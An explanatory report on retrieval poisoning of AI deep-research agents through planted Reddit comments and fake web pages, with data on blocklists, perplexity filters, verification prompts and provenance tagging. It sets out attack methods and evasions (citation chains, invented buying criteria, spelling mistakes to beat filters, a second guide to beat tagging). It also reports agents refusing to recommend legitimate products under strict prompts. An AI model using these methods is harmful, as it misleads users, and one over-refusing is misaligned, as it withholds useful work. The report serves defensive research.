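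According to PPC Land, Google has been the only search engine able to index recent Reddit content since Reddit changed its crawling rules in July 2024. A newly planted comment is therefore more likely to reach an agent that searches through Google than an agent that uses another public index.

Google may be giving some forum posts more prominence. Mashable's *AI is fueling Reddit's spam problem* (2026) carries a headline saying that AI Mode labels some Reddit and social media posts "Expert Advice". If a planted comment received that label, readers would have even less reason to doubt it.

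The most visible change at OpenAI is a sharp fall in ChatGPT's citations of Reddit, which tracking firms reported in August 2026. Their counts cannot show whether OpenAI was responding to spam or had changed its search system for another reason.

Zhang told 404 Media that preventing bad answers is more the AI companies' problem than Reddit's, because embarrassing results hurt the companies' interests. They may soon also have a legal reason to prevent bad answers, at least in Germany, where a court has ruled that Google can be liable for statements in its AI Overviews.

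### Why researchers have not tested a commercial product end to end

In their November 2026 review of 34 studies, Luo and colleagues found none in which researchers planted a false claim on the web, let a commercial deep-research product find it through its own search, and counted how many reports repeated it. Nine of the studies concerned deep-research systems. Four of those used the real web, but they examined jailbreaks, guardrails, invented references and what network traffic reveals.

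The review excluded news reports and company blogs, so it would have missed a test by a journalist or a marketing firm. The Apollo-9 investigation would not have filled this gap anyway, because it tested chatbots and used newly published pages.

Outsiders cannot alter the search results that commercial agents receive, so to test these agents a researcher would have to change a page on the live web, where anyone could read the false claim. Zhang and colleagues considered this "ethically unacceptable". The danger of an invented peptide is obvious. An invented restaurant would do less harm, but it would still waste people's time, and other websites and AI systems could copy the claim before the researchers deleted it.

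In 2025, University of Zurich researchers were caught experimenting on Reddit users by posting AI-generated comments in the debating community r/changemyview, part of what Engadget calls Reddit's "contentious history" with AI.

Partial tests avoid some of these problems. Zhu and colleagues gave false documents to Gemini Deep Research through its interface for local sources, and Zendel and colleagues asked browser assistants about a page on the researchers' own website. Neither test required the product to find a stranger's comment by itself.

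Luo and colleagues propose that researchers work with AI companies in controlled copies of the web. A company could let its real product search as usual and add the false text to the results before the model reads them, much as GEOSTORM does for open systems. Researchers could then measure how often the product retrieves an altered page and repeats the false claim, without exposing anyone to that claim. To learn how long a real comment stays up, they would also need removal records from Reddit, ideally for promotional comments that moderators caught late.

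## Tests of defences

A developer can try to stop a planted recommendation before it reaches the model, while the model is researching, or after the model has written the report. Testing any of these defences requires measuring both how often the attack still succeeds and how good the reports are when there is no attack, because an agent that refused to recommend anything would resist every planted recommendation but be useless.

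Some researchers take only the first measurement, and most do not test defences. Of the 34 studies that Luo and colleagues reviewed, 14 tested at least one defence, and eight of those used defences based on prompts or surface features of the text. Almost none tested a defence against an attacker who knew about it and adapted.

### Excluding user-generated sites

The simplest defence is to discard search results from sites where users write the content. Zhang and colleagues gave Co-STORM a blocklist of the eight sites they count as user-generated content and ran their 176 questions with and without it. Text on a blocked site cannot reach the model, so they planted nothing in either set of runs and needed only to measure what the reports would lose.

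| Average per question | No blocking | Eight sites blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Pages retrieved | 12.5 | 10.2 |
| Findings stored | 17.1 | 15.2 |
| Length of report (words) | 547 | 514 |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.30 | 4.26 |
| Diversity of sources | 0.604 | 0.585 |

Co-STORM did not run extra searches to replace the missing pages, so it worked from fewer pages. The quality score comes from Prometheus, a language model built for grading text, which rated each report's coverage, novelty, relevance and depth. The diversity figure is one minus the average similarity between the sources.

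The quality score fell by 0.04, or 1% of the scale's range. Zhang and colleagues' measurements barely support the claim in their abstract that dropping UGC degrades the reports, or the claim in their introduction that none of their defences stops the attack without doing so.

They caution that the measurements may be unreliable because a grader of this kind mainly responds to how well the model organises its material, and GPT-4o-mini can write an orderly report from ten pages as easily as from twelve. The diversity figure also fails to capture much of what distinguishes forum posts, such as first-person stories and informal language.

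I think the objection is reasonable. A report on Mexican food in Austin could draw on newspaper lists, read well and leave out the place that regulars prefer, and a grader without local knowledge would miss the omission. But because the experiment can't detect such losses, it leaves open whether blocking makes reports much less useful or hardly affects them. A better test would show both reports to people who live in Austin, or who have cancelled an Xfinity contract, and ask which one they would rather have had.

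The loss from blocking user-generated content probably also depends on the system. OmniThink retrieves only 5.9 pages per question, so blocking would leave it with about 4.5 unless it searched again. Zhang and colleagues tested only Co-STORM. OpenAI sells a research agent that rarely cites forums, but its users may still miss useful information.

Blocking protects only against text planted on the listed sites. It doesn't cover a company's customer forum that is missing from the list, or an ordinary website that someone has broken into. Luo and colleagues point out a related weakness in scoring sites by authority. The score applies to the whole site, so a comment on a respected site gets that site's score.

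### Screening text by how surprising it is

A developer who wants to keep the forums can examine each retrieved text and discard the suspicious ones. One common test uses perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. The model goes through the text and gives a probability to each word, based on the words before it. For a text of *N* words,

**perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × the sum of ln p(word | preceding words)).**

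If the model gives every word a probability of 1/30, the perplexity is 30. Predictable prose has a lower perplexity than gibberish.

Perplexity filters can catch some older attacks on RAG systems, in which a program assembles a string of characters that the retrieval software ranks highly but that reads as nonsense. They are less likely to catch a planted recommendation, because it is an ordinary sentence.

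Zhang and colleagues compared 300 forum snippets that contained planted text with 300 genuine snippets of the same length. They used three measures of fluency: perplexity under the small model GPT-2, the average position of a snippet's words in GPT-2's list of likely next words, and Binoculars, a detector that compares the predictions of two models. On all three, the snippets with planted text were slightly more fluent than the genuine ones.

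Each measure's AUROC is the probability that it correctly ranks two randomly chosen snippets, one planted and one genuine. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The three measures scored between 0.615 and 0.675, but only if fluency is treated as the sign of planted text. An ordinary perplexity filter removes the less fluent text instead, so it would discard a real diner's fragmentary comment and keep the advertisement.

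Reversing the filter to discard low-perplexity snippets would not make it effective. On a scale that appears to be the logarithm of perplexity, genuine snippets averaged 3.51 (standard deviation 0.45) and snippets with planted text averaged 3.29 (standard deviation 0.28). If both sets follow a bell curve, a filter strict enough to catch half of the planted snippets would also discard about 31% of the genuine ones. An attacker could also evade the reversed filter by adding a spelling mistake to raise the snippet's perplexity.

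Luo and colleagues cite a similar result from Yu and colleagues' 2026 paper on SCI-Defense, in which perplexity filters, content safety classifiers and automatic paraphrasing caught none of the manipulations that relied on the meaning of the text.

### Screening text with a language model

A language model could judge both the meaning and the fluency of a snippet. Zhang and colleagues calculated the cost of this check, assuming one extra call to the model for each snippet, but did not test its accuracy.

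| Extra model calls per question | STORM | Co-STORM | OmniThink | Increase over normal calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-generated pages only | 5.3 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 7–11% |
| All retrieved pages | 28.4 | 12.5 | 5.9 | 33–61% |

Screening only the user-generated pages looks affordable. It is less clear that a model could tell a planted recommendation from a sincere one, since Reddit moderators often have to check the account's history to do so.

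Even a good detector would discard many genuine comments if planted ones are rare. Suppose 1% of forum snippets contain planted text, and the detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 snippets, it would discard nine planted ones and about 50 genuine ones. These rates are invented, but the problem is general, because people who ask for recommendations want comments that praise a brand.

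Zhang and colleagues raise the same concern about training a small classifier to detect planted comments. They add that nobody has a labelled collection of planted and genuine comments to train it on, and that attackers would change their style once it was in use.

Luo and colleagues did test a language model as a screen, but for a narrower task. Qwen3.8-Flash read every new page and discarded any that tried to give orders to an AI system. It caught every page with a planted instruction and discarded no honest page. The attacker's product never came first when the screen was used, but it had come first in only five of 160 runs without it.

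When the attacker planted an invented measurement as a buying criterion, the same screen flagged none of the attacker's pages, and the attacker's product still came first in 20.0% of runs. Screening also increased the amount of text the models processed in a normal run by 69%. A developer's existing screen for prompt injection is unlikely to stop planted praise either.

### Keeping follow-up searches on topic

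Some attacks depend on changing what the agent searches for next. *FORGE* proposed comparing each follow-up query with the user's original question and dropping those that stray too far. Luo and colleagues reported that, in a test on ten questions, this reduced the contaminated share of the research from 38.5% to 18.3%.

They tried a version of this method against the planted criterion, with the threshold set to keep 90% of the follow-up queries in runs without an attack. The method dropped 39.2% of the queries that named the invented measurement and 9.1% of normal ones. The share of runs in which the agent searched for the measurement fell from 75.6% to 54.4%, but the attacker's product came first just as often as before.

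A search for an invented property of power stations is still about power stations, so a similarity threshold can't reliably separate it from a normal follow-up query. Median similarity, on a scale with a maximum of 1, was 0.42 for such queries and 0.60 for normal ones, and the two groups overlapped heavily. A stricter threshold would also block many of the useful follow-up searches that are the point of deep research. Dropping follow-up queries also doesn't help when the agent finds the attacker's pages in its first round of searches, which often happened.

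A comment planted in a popular thread depends even less on an unusual query. If the user wants Mexican restaurants in Austin, the agent finds the thread by searching for them.

### Telling the agent to weigh its sources

Adding instructions to the agent's prompt takes almost no extra computation. Chen and colleagues based theirs on security guidance published by OWASP, a software security non-profit. Their instructions rank evidence in five tiers, tell the agent to check that websites are authentic, and require two or three independent sources before accepting a claim. They also warn that any page may contain hostile instructions.

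They tested the prompt on three of the models in SearchGEO. Each cell gives the attack success rate in percent without and with the prompt.

| Model | All six attacks | False consensus | Authority plus citation chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4 → 24.6 | 72.7 → 54.5 | 65.9 → 68.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1 → 12.9 | 34.1 → 13.6 | 61.4 → 45.5 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4 → 6.1 | 29.5 → 6.8 | 45.5 → 25.0 |

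The prompt helped all three models overall, but it did not help Gemini 3 Flash against the citation chain, where the attack's success rate rose by only one case out of 44. Nearly half of Gemini's improvement came from invented findings hidden in parts of a page that readers don't see, where the success rate fell from 18.2% to zero. This improvement is less relevant to forum comments, which are visible.

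An agent that follows a rule requiring two or three independent sources can still be misled by the citation chain, because the attacker's three linked pages look like three independent sources.

Chen and colleagues did not measure whether the prompt made ordinary answers less useful. This is a concern because the most resistant model in their study, Claude Sonnet 4.6, sometimes dismissed a legitimate product as fake even without the prompt.

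The software around a model can also raise or lower the attack success rate. When Chen and colleagues ran the same three models inside the assistant OpenClaw's standard set-up, the overall rate fell to 12.9% for DeepSeek and 13.6% for MiniMax but rose to 34.1% for Gemini. On pages with forged authority, Gemini's rate rose from 27.3% to 59.1%. The researchers did not determine which part of the set-up caused the changes. A defence that works with one model therefore needs retesting when the developer switches to another.

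How specific the instruction is also matters. *DRNOISE* compared several prompts on GPT-5.4, in the test where a short trade review contains a false answer and the agent must combine business records to find the true one. It tested each prompt in a single run of 100 questions.

| Instruction added to the prompt | Correct answers with the false document (%) | Previously correct answers that became the false one (%) |
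|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 84.0 |
| Check that the retrieved documents support the answer | 28 | 69.1 |
| Check any answer stated in a summary against the underlying records | 67 | 19.8 |
| Cite at least two underlying records for the answer | 64 | 21.0 |

The general reminder helped a little, and the two specific instructions helped a great deal. But writing the specific instructions required knowing in advance that the false answer would appear in a summary and the truth in the records. *DRNOISE* therefore treats them as a test of whether the model can recover, not as a fair test of a defence.

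Developers could warn a research agent in advance that forum praise may be advertising and tell it to look for an address, a menu or an independent review before recommending a restaurant. Zhang and colleagues did not test an instruction like this on their three systems. Such an instruction might well expose an invented restaurant, but it would be much weaker against a real restaurant whose owner writes fake praise, because the address and the menu would be genuine.

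Luo and colleagues report that, in Bi and colleagues' tests, defensive prompts made agents verify more but rarely led them to correct a claim they had already accepted. In the tests with altered datasets, prompts for critical analysis also failed to improve detection.

### What caution costs

Luo and colleagues measured usefulness as well as safety. They told their agent to cross-check its sources, to distrust measurements and rankings reported by only a few sources or by promotional ones, and to base its conclusions on claims with several independent sources. The table compares this verification prompt with their other defences, including provenance tagging, which records how the agent found each page. Each percentage is based on 160 runs with two models.

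| Defence | Correct product first, no attack (%) | Attacker's product first, planted criterion (%) | Correct product first, planted criterion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 20.0 | 73.1 |
| Screening for instructions | 100.0 | 20.0 | 73.1 |
| Dropping off-topic queries | 100.0 | 20.0 | 75.0 |
| Verification prompt | 86.2 | 8.8 | 66.2 |
| Provenance tagging | 100.0 | 15.0 | 78.1 |

The verification prompt cut the attacker's wins by more than half. On a third model, Kimi-K3, it cut them from six in 20 runs to none. But the agent picked the correct product less often, with or without an attack. It declined to name a best product in 12.5% of runs without an attack and 22.5% of runs with one. The drop in correct picks was largest for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from 100% to 76.2% without an attack.

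Whether this is a good trade depends on how common attacks are and how much harm a bad recommendation does. Suppose a fraction *q* of questions meets this attack, and picking the attacker's product does *L* times as much harm as failing to pick the right one. Without an attack, the prompt loses 13.8 correct picks per 100 questions. With an attack, it loses 6.9 correct picks but prevents 11.2 wins for the attacker. The prompt is therefore worth using when

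**11.2 × q × L > 13.8 × (1 − q) + 6.9 × q.**

*L* has to be more than about 120 if one question in 100 is exposed to the attack, but about 12 is enough if one in ten is. Hardly any robot vacuum recommendation is 120 times worse than no recommendation, but a recommendation about an unknown compound that someone plans to inject could be. An agent could therefore reasonably apply a strict prompt to medical questions and a looser one to restaurant questions.

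The exact numbers apply only to this test, in which every question had one clear answer. On real shopping questions, where reviewers disagree, requiring several independent sources might make the agent decline to answer more often.

### Tracing pages to a common origin

Luo and colleagues' own proposal, provenance tagging, addresses a weakness in counting sources. Pages can seem to confirm one another when the agent found them all by following the same lead.

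Suppose an agent is comparing portable power stations. In its first round it reads a dozen pages, and only one, a buying guide on site A, mentions the invented "Transient Load Stability Index".

1. The agent wants to search for the index. Before the search, the tagging program counts how many sites have mentioned the term so far. The answer is one, so it marks the query as coming from a single source.
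2. The search returns a laboratory report on site B and an explainer on site C. The program labels both pages as descending from that query.
3. When the agent takes notes and writes its report, it sees these labels, along with an instruction not to let a criterion decide the outcome if only such pages support it.

Without the labels, the agent would see three websites that all treat the index as important. The labels keep sites B and C from counting as further support for site A's claim, because the agent found them by searching for the index. Any page found that way will mention the index, so finding two is no evidence that buyers should care about it. The rule depends only on how the agent reached the pages, so it can be applied without knowing whether the same person wrote both.

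If the explainer on site C had already appeared in the first round, two sites would have mentioned the index before the agent searched for it, and the program would not have marked the query. This would apparently have happened in the run on power stations that Luo and colleagues describe in detail, because its first searches returned both the guide and the explainer. Overall, the tagging took effect in only 21.2% of the attacked runs.

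That explains why the benefit was small. Tagging kept the attacker's product out of first place in eight of the 32 runs where it had come first without tagging, and it caused no new failures. In runs without an attack, its mislabelling rate was 3.8%, and it never turned a correct pick into a wrong one. But the attacker could defeat it by placing a second buying guide on another website. With that second guide in place, the attack's success rate was 18.8% without tagging and 17.5% with it.

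Planted comments would often escape this tagging. If the agent reads about Sol Azteca in a forum thread and then searches for the name, the program would label the results of that search. But if the agent copies the recommendation from the thread without a follow-up search, the program would label nothing. To cover that case, it would have to label every recommendation that has only one source, including the sincere ones.

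RobustRAG, by Xiang and colleagues (2024), also limits the influence of each source. As Luo and colleagues describe it, the system writes a separate answer from each retrieved text and then combines the answers. A single planted comment would affect only one answer out of many. The system can guarantee a sound result as long as the number of false texts stays below a limit, but the guarantee covers only one round of retrieval, and a research agent runs many. The method also assumes that most of the retrieved texts are honest, which may not hold for an obscure product that few people besides its seller discuss.

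### Checking the finished report

The last opportunity for defence comes after the report is written. Zhang and colleagues first tested whether a successful attack makes the report look unusual. They compared each poisoned report with the same system's clean report on the same question. As a baseline, they compared pairs of clean reports on the same topic. The table gives the average similarity in meaning, where 1 is the maximum.

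| System | Poisoned report and its clean version | Pairs of clean reports on the topic |
|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 0.857 | 0.723 |
| STORM | 0.889 | 0.796 |
| OmniThink | 0.858 | 0.758 |

A poisoned report was therefore more like its clean version than two clean reports were like each other. A second, word-by-word comparison showed the same pattern with smaller gaps.

The baseline makes the attack look even less visible than it is, because it pairs clean reports that answer different questions on a topic, while a poisoned report and its clean version answer the same question. Comparing two clean reports on the same question would have been fairer. The conclusion is probably still right, because the attack may add only a sentence or two to a report of about 550 words, and a real user has no clean version to compare it with.

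Citation checks test whether the cited page supports the sentence. Luo and colleagues note that these checks can confirm only that the report agrees with its source, not that the source is true. A report that calls Sol Azteca "highly recommended" and cites the thread that recommends it would pass.

The check should still flag the report that praised the invented restaurant but cited two competitors' websites, and perhaps the supplement report that turned one planted comment into a claim about several users. Both flags would result from the agent's own errors in using its sources. A more careful agent would repeat the planted claim with an accurate citation and pass the check.

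A stricter method is to research each claim again. Zhu and colleagues gave the finished report to a second agent that ran on the same model and could search. The second agent picked out the claims that mattered to the conclusion and looked for evidence on each. It kept claims that the evidence supported, corrected those that the evidence contradicted, and qualified or removed those that remained unsettled.

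They also tested a verification prompt at the start of the research, which told the agent to rely only on claims with primary or independent support. They ran both defences on the open system DeerFlow with three models, using false documents styled as research papers from prestigious institutions. The table gives the share of reports that adopted the false conclusion, for the best and worst of the three models under each defence.

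| Defence | Best model (%) | Worst model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 76 |
| Verification prompt at the start | 37 | 57 |
| Claim-by-claim check at the end | 20 | 58 |
| Both | 15 | 62 |

The final check could be very effective, but its effect depended heavily on the model. Using both defences worked best for DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B. With Intern-S1-Pro, the false conclusion survived slightly more often under both defences (62%) than under either alone (57% and 58%). With 100 reports per condition, a gap of four or five points could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the second defence added anything for that model. Zhu and colleagues report only how often the false conclusion survived, so it is unknown how many true claims the second agent weakened or removed.

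They suggest that the second agent sometimes found the false documents again and accepted them, because it searched the same collection as the first. The same could happen on the open web. An agent that checks a restaurant tip from Reddit by searching for the restaurant's name may well find the same thread. The check would be more likely to work if the second agent knew which pages the first had relied on and had to find support elsewhere.
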